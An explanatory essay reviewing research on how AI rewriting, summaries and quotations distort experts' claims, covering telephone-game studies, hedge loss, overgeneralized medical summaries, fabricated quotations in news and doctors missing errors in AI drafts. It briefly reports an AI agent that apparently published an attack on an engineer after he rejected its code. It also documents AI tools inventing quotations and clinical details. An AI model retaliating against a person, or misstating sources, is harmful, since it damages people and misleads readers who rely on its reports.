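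Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can limit such damage, for example by checking the work as they go. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the post gives no figures for how much they help.

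The models have also improved quickly. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later. Newer models have since replaced the three leaders in the table and may well lose less. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that losses can accumulate than of their size today.

### Telephone games

In the children's game of telephone, a message changes as players whisper it from one to the next. Several research groups have run a version of this with LLMs, feeding each output back in as the next input. The tasks were mostly rephrasing, summarizing and translating, which are closer to what happens to an expert's text than splitting up a ledger is.

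In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the item said that a bus had been fined, and after 100 rounds, that a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. With the same model, news items lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. The models were small even for their time, and no publisher translates an article 100 times, so the speed matters less than the difference between languages. An expert who can't read Thai would also struggle to check the Thai version.

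Errors also built up without translation. When Mohamed and colleagues told the models to rephrase English news stories and keep the full meaning, the stories still lost accuracy, and the loss showed no clear sign of leveling off by round 100.

Repeated rewriting can also make different texts more alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rewrites and measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a line predicting the final value from the initial one:

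> final = I + s × initial

If s is between –1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the same value, I/(1 – s), which the researchers call an attractor. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with I equal to 7 and s equal to 0.5. After one chain of 50 rewrites, a research abstract that starts at 18 years ends at 16, and a simple news story that starts at 8 ends at 11. Another 50 rewrites bring them to 15 and 12.5, and both keep getting closer to 14 as the chain is repeated.

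Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every model, task and property they tried. The pull was weakest when models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they were told to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they were told to continue it. The models were older, but the result fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that a single LLM edit moved different students' essays in roughly the same direction.

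For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and marked 26 pieces of information in it, including names, figures, quotations and hedges. Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the article through a chain of 100 steps, with the instruction to share "the important parts". On average only 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The names of people and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared, so an expert's name could stay in a story after her caveats have gone. Readers rated texts that had gone through such chains as more credible than the originals, but remembered the facts less well.

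The instruction to share only the important parts explains some of this loss. But most derivative versions also leave things out, so the experiment is a fair, if extreme, example of them.

### Hedges over five rewrites

Five rewrites are more realistic than 100. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports up to five times. Another LLM judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original.

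The scientific findings changed mostly at the first paraphrase, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain with further rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For all five models, the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat, so the errors didn't cancel out. The radiology sentences may have kept changing because they had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, which left more for later rounds to remove.

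The annotators in this study disagreed, as people often do, about how certain a sentence sounds, so the exact percentages are approximate. But the judge agreed with the annotators' average view better than a typical annotator did, and the difference between the two kinds of text is large. Repeated rewriting may do the most harm to carefully hedged texts.

The rewrites in a real chain also follow different instructions. One model might weaken a claim to satisfy reviewers, as in Liao and colleagues' experiments, and the next might strengthen a different claim for a news audience. The overall tone could then look about right even though both claims are wrong.

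Checks of a text's general meaning can also miss losses of detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), an LLM rephrased medical notes five times. Software trained on the notes could still predict about as well which patients would return to the hospital, but it got steadily worse at assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on fine clinical details.

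### Slowing the drift

Repeated rewriting doesn't always degrade a text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on short work briefs containing 12 facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets, with each model restating the complete brief. After six steps, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the stronger of the two models, had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. It kept all of them when told to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. A very small model kept only 61–82%.

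Zeng concludes that a text degrades only if the model is weak or the task involves changing the content. If so, several rounds of light copyediting by a good model may do little harm to the facts, and the danger comes from the summaries and adaptations that follow. The briefs were synthetic, though, and most of the facts were ones a model can copy exactly. When a model rewords a sentence, it is harder to preserve how strongly the researcher believes the finding.

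Instructions strongly affect the results of these experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated a telephone-game study in which models had been told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". It left out those words and concluded that the original study's high accuracy came from the prompt. Mohamed and colleagues also preserved more of the facts by telling the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

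Instructions are less effective at preserving hedges. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases that kept the original meaning and level of certainty and added no unsupported content. Together, these instructions reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its word choices less random, may help preserve facts but weaken hedges. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in Mohamed and colleagues' translations dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Belem and colleagues tested single rewrites at zero and found that certainty changed more often than at their normal setting, mostly by increasing. An operator who lowers the temperature to keep an expert's figures intact could therefore overstate her conclusions.

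Even a perfect copy preserves earlier mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one at the third step, the wrong name remained at the sixth step in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Early errors therefore matter most. A mistake in the copyedit can reach the summary, the translation and the news story, but one introduced in the summary doesn't affect the article itself.

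An operator could add an automatic check after each step, but the check would need something like the checklist Kaliutau tested. Without a checklist, an AI judge approved a reworded passage even though it had detected a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

Software can also lock some sentences against changes. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system for documents in LaTeX, a format common in mathematics and computer science. The system restricts an AI edit to authorized files and a set number of lines, and blocks changes to named passages. It stopped all the faults the researchers planted in their main test, though it can't tell whether an authorized change is correct. The epidemiologist could use something similar to lock the sentence about falls before anyone copyedits her paper.

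Each new version needs checking against the text the expert approved. "Was associated with fewer falls" could become "was linked to fewer falls", then "helped prevent falls", then "prevents falls". Someone who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every change.

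## How AI summaries and quotations misstate what an expert said

A summary leaves out most of what an expert wrote, so it can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the epidemiologist's paper also contains this caution:

> Doctors chose which men received the drug, and they may have chosen the fitter ones.

An AI summary of the paper might read:

> The study found that the drug is associated with fewer falls in people over 60.

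This summary at least keeps the word "associated", but it drops the caution, so many readers will assume that the drug prevented the falls. It also presents a finding about 212 men as true of everyone over 60.

A dropped qualification can make a result look weaker, too. The toolkit to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, includes errors that ChatGPT and similar AI assistants made when answering questions about the news. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source it cited, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to tell, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would calculate a share of 11%, but the researchers had found that climate change intensified 86% of the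 events they could assess.

Summaries can also confuse an expert's own findings with work she cites. If the epidemiologist's introduction mentions an earlier trial in which the drug prevented falls in nursing homes, a summary may report that as her result, giving her credit that belongs to the people who ran the trial. In a similar case from the toolkit, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In another answer, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, though the criticism wasn't SVT's. Similarly, when scholars describe a position in order to argue against it, a summary may attribute that position to them.

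### From a sample to everyone

Overgeneralizing from a sample is the easiest of these errors to count. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 were of 100 full articles on clinical studies.

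The researchers looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a statement about particular people into one about a whole category, which linguists call a generic. It can also put a past result in the present tense or turn a finding into advice. "The drug reduces falls in older adults" is a generic in the present tense, and "Doctors should give older adults the drug" is advice as well.

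Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the LLMs' summaries of those abstracts contained one. The researchers asked only for a summary in one condition and included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" in the prompt in the other.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
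| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's most prominent figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. That range is a net increase, calculated by subtracting the 20% for the original abstracts from the percentages for the summaries.

Surprisingly, asking for accuracy made things worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that the cause may be something like the "pink elephant" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more. The instruction also doesn't define "inaccuracy", and changing "was" to "is" may not count as one. That could explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

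In Liao and colleagues' much newer experiments, asking for scientific accuracy also led to more altered claims, though most of the altered claims became weaker. Operators can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt will bring the result closer to what the author wrote. Naming the details to preserve, such as who took part and for how long, seems more promising, but neither study tested that for summaries.

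In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for paraphrases, so an operator should test the setting on their own task.

### Comparing the summaries with human ones

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human summaries to contain one.

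That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread as five times as many summaries. If a third of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 2.4 to 1, or 71% of the LLM summaries, which is just over twice the human share. The comparison also left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the original abstracts. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, and a university press office might have done worse than the experts who write for it.

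The researchers' measure relies mostly on grammar, so it treats trivial and serious changes alike. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed "was frequent" to "is common" in a finding about genital herpes, as many human editors would. In another, about a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb, DeepSeek changed the abstract's "was safe and could be performed successfully" to "a safe and effective treatment option". This change matters far more, because surgeons can perform a procedure successfully without helping the patient much. Authors also vary in how broadly they state their conclusions. Broad conclusions appeared in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, but in only 20 of the medical ones.

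The researchers compared each summary with the original text and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true. A summary counted as overgeneralizing if it went further than the author had, even if the evidence would have supported it. The study is therefore more useful for checking whether summaries match what experts said than for finding out whether readers came away with false beliefs about medicine.

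Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but their results for medical abstracts were more mixed when the request was simple. The rate of broad conclusions rose from 51% with LLaMA 2 to 89% with LLaMA 3.3, and from 19% with Claude 2 to 40% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But DeepSeek (46%) and ChatGPT-4.5 (41%) both did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers ran their last tests in March 2025, and all ten models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the summary tools a publisher might use in late 2026. The publisher could, however, code those tools' summaries in the same way.

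### When the AI sees only the abstract

An AI tool may have access only to a paper's abstract because the rest is behind a paywall. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The ratings, from 1 to 10, measured how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

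In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section. Those six covered subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally confident.

Thelwall infers that an AI relying on abstracts may pass on findings with too much certainty. That is plausible, but the study didn't test any summaries. A single model also produced all the ratings, with the whole article as input each time. It may have rated discussions as more cautious partly because discussions are usually cautious.

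If the inference is right, some of the overconfidence comes from how people write abstracts. The epidemiologist has perhaps 250 words for hers and could easily save the caution about fitter men for the discussion section. A tool that reads only the abstract could summarize it perfectly and still leave out the main reason to doubt that the drug works. A publisher that summarizes its own articles, as the ACM does, has less excuse because it has the full text.

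### Quotations that nobody said

AI tools also put quotation marks around words that the named person never used. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives some idea of how often this happens. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and its journalists rated the answers.

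The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with the quotation's accuracy. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted people least often.

Some quotations seem to have been invented. Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the phrase doesn't appear in the source it cited. Other quotations were real but were attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but those were the words of his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

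Assistants also altered real quotations. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word. ChatGPT quoted him as denouncing a "stupid trade war", which attributed the journalists' words "trade war" to Trudeau.

AI summaries can also make the opposite mistake and repeat an expert's exact words without quotation marks, so she gets no credit for the wording. A journalist at the American broadcaster NPR found that Perplexity had failed to distinguish direct quotations from paraphrase, which can amount to plagiarism.

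The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. This matters less for judging quotations than for judging "sufficient context", because anyone can compare a quotation with its source. The questions were also about current affairs, so the assistants might make more or fewer mistakes when quoting a scientific paper.

The figures are probably too high for current assistants. The BBC had run a smaller test of its own about six months earlier, and the share of answers it checked that had significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, even though the first round used paid versions of some of the assistants. Nieman Lab reported that in the first round, 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. That figure can't be compared directly with the later 12%, which is a share of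 answers, not quotations.

The EBU wrote in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's article *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

### What quotation marks promise

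Quotation marks indicate a speaker's exact words, but Perplexity changed the words inside them in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, England. It quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". According to the BBC article it cited, she had said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000".

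Perplexity's version would be a fair paraphrase, and Graham might well agree with it, but it is false as a quotation. "Savage" is a word a union leader chooses for a fight, while "drastic pay reductions" could come from a consultant's report. Readers judge people partly by how they put things, so the altered quotation misleads them about Graham.

A false quotation can damage an expert more than a loose paraphrase. If a news story reports that an epidemiologist believes a drug prevents falls, her colleagues may suspect that the reporter simplified her view. But if the story quotes her as saying "This drug prevents falls", they will probably conclude that she exaggerated her study's findings. Other writers may then repeat the quotation without checking it because it looks like her own words. A false quotation can also have legal consequences that a loose paraphrase would not.

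### Two corrections

On April 14, 2026, a New York Times article falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article attributed the quotation to a speech in March. It appeared on page A7 of the printed paper and stayed online unchanged until May 1.

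The newspaper then replaced the remark with quotations from a speech Poilievre had given in April. Its editors explained in a note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the AI had presented a summary of his views as a quotation and that the reporter should have checked it. They added that Poilievre hadn't used the word "turncoats" in the April speech.

The note doesn't say whether the summary was a fair account of Poilievre's views. If it was, the newspaper could have printed much the same content without quotation marks and would have had little to correct.

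The technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake on February 13, 2026, in an article about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. The article included quotations that seemed to come from Shambaugh's blog. In a response that Techdirt reprinted, Shambaugh said that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him and that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed".

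Ars Technica retracted the article. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized in a note on February 15 for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Fisher said this had broken the site's policy of clearly labeling AI-generated material. Even with a label, the quotations would still have been falsely attributed to Shambaugh. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) quotes Fisher as saying that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Futurism later confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed the reporter.

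According to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter was working from bed with a fever when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". In his published statement, he said that the tool failed to process the blog post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which the article then presented as quotations. A reporter can't tell from a paraphrase in their notes alone that the wording isn't the speaker's.

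More editing doesn't necessarily catch false quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, described a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before its author discovered 26 quotations in it that didn't hold up. An editor improving the prose has little reason to suspect a quotation that reads well, and can't confirm it without checking the source.

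An ordinary text search can do much of this checking. Searching Shambaugh's blog post for the words attributed to him would have found nothing, and the reporter could then have removed them. A search is less useful when a quotation is credited to the wrong person, as when Svyrydenko's words were attributed to Zelensky, because the words are in the source, next to her name. It also fails when an AI has translated the quotation, because the translated words aren't in the original. Someone who knows both languages then has to compare the translation with the original.

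## Whether the named expert catches the errors

A text search can find an altered quotation, but somebody has to read the text to find an altered claim. Most of the rules described so far leave that reading to the named expert. ICMJE, for example, makes approval of the final version a condition of authorship. Such rules prevent errors only if the expert notices them when checking.

The evidence on whether experts catch the errors isn't encouraging. Most of it comes from medicine, where many doctors now send messages and sign records that an AI has drafted.

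### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The exercise was a simulation, and the doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

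- a mistake in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that each error in the AI-drafted replies to patients was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, doctors missed the errors in about two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited.

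Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each flawed draft without fixing the error. A record that an expert edited a text is therefore weak evidence that she found its mistakes. The doctors didn't seem to realize how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a reliable detection rate. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment also can't show whether they would have made similar mistakes writing alone. Their task was harder than an author's in one respect, because they had no text of their own to compare with the draft. The epidemiologist has her original sentence, so she should notice "reduces" more easily if she compares the two versions.

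### Notes on consultations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the doctor then edits and signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts about their own patients during a 2024 pilot. They reported that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't the plan.

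These figures include only the errors the doctors noticed. The scribe's vendor separately reported that doctors had left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no changes, since the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared notes with transcripts instead of relying on what doctors noticed. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, and two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 errors. But the percentage depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is, and it ranged from 28% to 97% when different standards were applied to a sample of the same notes.

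Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note described an examination of the patient's rash anyway. A doctor who signed that note would be claiming to have seen a rash they hadn't seen.

Neither study measured how many errors doctors catch. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) did, on a very small scale, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency doctors in Seoul edited AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 past cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced doctor left it in. That catch rate is far higher than in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, but it is based on one fairly obvious error.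 The doctors had also written up the same cases by hand in a session that ended an hour earlier.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to look for important information missing from AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they spent over 11 minutes on each document. An LLM decided what counted as an omission, but it agreed with clinicians nearly as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

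There is also some evidence from everyday use of an older technology, speech-recognition software. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated to it in 2016. A transcriptionist corrected each note, and then the doctor checked and signed it. The doctors' check reduced the number of clinically significant errors left by the transcriptionists from 41 to 21. In one note, a doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

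Detection rates of a third to a half would leave many errors in place. In the pilot at Davis, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. If 5.3% of those drafts contained a serious error, about 400 drafts would be affected, and a check that caught half of them would leave about 200 in patients' records. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different tasks and doctors may look harder for dangerous errors than for harmless ones.

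### Why experts miss errors

These experiments are much better at measuring how often experts miss errors than at explaining why. Biro and colleagues suggested several causes, including fatigue and too much trust in the AI, but didn't test them.

One of their suggestions was that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) likewise argues that AI scribes are right so often that doctors are tempted to stop checking. If so, experts could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as AI improves, though the total number they miss might still fall. Researchers could test this explanation by varying how many of the drafts are flawed.

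Fluent writing probably hides errors too. Speech-recognition software often produced nonsense, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, which a reader can spot without knowing anything about the case. An LLM's mistakes are usually in good English. Kaliutau found that AI judges missed more changes of meaning when the surrounding prose had also been reworded. This is the closest experimental support, but people may not behave like AI judges.

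Authors may also see what they meant instead of what is on the page. The epidemiologist knows that her study found only an association, so she might read "reduces" as shorthand for that. This can't explain the misses in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, because the doctors hadn't written the drafts. Familiarity could also help authors catch errors, as it may have helped the doctors in Seoul, who already knew which procedures the patients had undergone. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give the same edits to authors and to strangers.

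A long list of trivial edits probably also makes a serious one easier to miss. In the comparison by August and colleagues, U-M GPT's ten deletions of key information were mixed in with 83 changes for readability. Those changes make the check longer, but August and colleagues didn't measure how many of the deletions an author would miss.

The time available for checking is often short. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where an AI drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the rest gave them more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about a study of 146,000 online conversations, reports that an AI's mistakes can also take up doctors' time. In Seoul, an AI cut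 the median time for a discharge note from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but much of that saving would disappear if doctors checked every line against the record. Even more time may not be enough, since the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues had 11 minutes per document and still missed half of the omissions.

### Ways of checking, and what they miss

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some doctors use only the sections of an AI draft that they consider reliable. This leaves them less to check, if they are right about which sections are reliable. An author who has to check a whole text needs other methods.

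Tracked changes would show the epidemiologist "reduces" next to "was associated with". However, they give a new claim no more prominence than a new comma, so they don't help much with a heavily edited text. They also don't help with a summary or a reply to a patient, because there is no earlier wording to mark. And they draw attention away from mistakes in unchanged text. The faulty quotations in Rosenbaum's book remained there through thousands of tracked changes.

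**Locking** quotations, names and numbers, with software like the system Chen and colleagues tested, prevents the AI from altering them. These details are worth protecting because clinicians often revise names, doses and details of tests in AI drafts, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* But an AI can keep every locked item and still change the meaning of the sentence. The oxycodone instruction kept the right drug, dose and interval but lost "as needed". An AI could also keep the number 212 and write that "the drug reduced falls in 212 older adults". Locking also preserves any mistake already in the locked items.

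Someone can check meaning more directly with **a list of claims**, by listing those in the original and looking for each one in the new version. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by Fox and colleagues, tested an automatic form of this on consultation notes. When simply asked to find problems, LLMs were fairly good at telling a correct note from one with added or altered content, but little better than chance when a fact was missing. The researchers then had an LLM list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Depending on the method, this detected 25% or 37% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 3% or 6% of the complete ones.

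The list helped, but the software still missed most of the omissions. It did especially badly when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. A similar omission in a research paper would be deleting the caution about fitter men from the abstract but leaving it in the discussion, where fewer people will read it.

People may not have the same difficulty with omissions. The review *For the record* warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. But Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors Biro and colleagues tested caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and missed most of both. A written list should help a human reader as well, though only with the claims on it. If the epidemiologist's list says "drug, fewer falls" and doesn't mention that this is an association, she could tick off the claim in a sentence that says the drug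 "reduces" falls.

**A second reader** is supported by better evidence than the other methods. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 63.6% of the notes had at least one clinically significant error before correction, 14.7% after the transcriptionist's edit and 7.8% after the doctor's. Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, probably because checking the text was their whole job and they could play back the recording.

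Suppose two readers each miss two-thirds of the errors, like the average doctor in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. If their misses are independent, both will miss ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 of the errors, or 44%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an error that one reader misses is likely to be missed by the other. Even the two annotators who searched the dictated notes for Zhou and colleagues each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, although most of those were minor. A second reader also needs the original text, because someone who sees only the summary of the falls study can't tell that the summary left out a caution.

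Software can act as the second reader. Bedi and colleagues used it to flag likely omissions and unsupported sentences in the AI summaries. Clinicians themselves found 60.3% of the omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the flags covered 79%, and the reviews took no longer. On long documents, however, the software had to flag 62–72% of the source sentences to meet its target for omissions, so a clinician checking the flags would have to reread most of the source. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them.

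### Rudkin's claim-preservation contract

All of these checks would be easier if the author had already written down which changes matter. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, proposed a way of doing this in October. Rudkin, a social statistician at the University of Manchester, calls it a claim-preservation contract. It isn't a legal document but a short record, made before a revision, of what the revision has to leave alone. The epidemiologist's might look like this:

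| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorized claim | In our sample of 212 men over 60, the drug was associated with fewer falls. |
| Prohibited claim | The drug reduces falls. |
| Limit of the evidence | The study can't show that the drug caused the difference, and it included no women. |
| Required qualification | Doctors chose which men received the drug, and they may have chosen the fitter ones. |
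| Fixed terms | A "fall" is any fall. An "injury" is a fall that needed treatment. |

The last row is there because copyeditors like to avoid repetition. If one alternated "falls" with "injuries", the paper would report a result the study didn't find.

Rudkin also ranks the considerations that can conflict during a revision:

1. Verified evidence and correct mathematics and statistics
2. The claim-preservation contract
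3. Binding requirements from the journal, editor or referees
4. The style of the particular journal
5. General rules of good writing
6. Local house-style preferences

A lower consideration counts only when it doesn't conflict with a higher one. The general rules of good writing favor "The drug reduces falls in older adults" for being shorter than the original, but the editor has to reject it because the contract prohibits the claim. "The drug may reduce falls" still suggests a cause, and as Rudkin notes, a hedge doesn't supply evidence that the study's design lacks. If the journal's word limit leaves no room for the sentence about fitter men, the epidemiologist has to cut something else, because the contract takes priority over the word limit. An editor could still write "the men who took the drug had fewer falls", as long as the other details stay in.

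The top two levels roughly correspond to the separate questions of whether a text is accurate and whether its author agreed to it. If someone finds a mistake in the statistics, the authorized claim has to change even though the epidemiologist approved it. Rudkin would treat that as reconsidering the research and update the contract deliberately. She wouldn't find a new conclusion in the proof and have to work out whether it was a style edit.

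The contract protects only what the author thought to include, and somebody has to compare each edit with it and can miss things. Rudkin's examples are invented, and he does not claim that the method improves manuscripts or their chances of publication, because nobody has yet studied whether it works. An experiment like the one by Biro and colleagues could test this by planting changes in authors' own papers and giving only half the authors a contract to check the changes against.

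## Scholarly publishers' AI copyediting and AI summaries

A written list of protected claims helps an author only if she sees the edited text while she can still change it. Scholarly publishers usually give her that chance with AI copyediting by sending her a proof. But some authors have discovered AI summaries of their published papers only by accident.

### A paper edited with Paperpal

A journal returned a paper to Jill Walker Rettberg, who studies digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway, and told her in a note that it had done "a light text edit" with Paperpal, an AI tool for academic writing. The note asked her to check all the edits. Rettberg therefore knew about the AI editing and could refuse each change, unlike most of the other authors in these disputes.

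The edit contained hundreds of small changes, and she rejected most of them. The tool put American spellings into a paper for a European journal, and changed "so" to "thus" or "therefore" and "don't" to "do not". Human copyeditors had annoyed her in similar ways before. But the tool also introduced mistakes. It changed "demonym", a word for the people of a particular place, such as "Parisian", to "denomination". It changed the surname "Perez y Perez" to "Perez and Perez". In a sentence explaining that "aer" means air in three languages, it changed "means" to "indicates".

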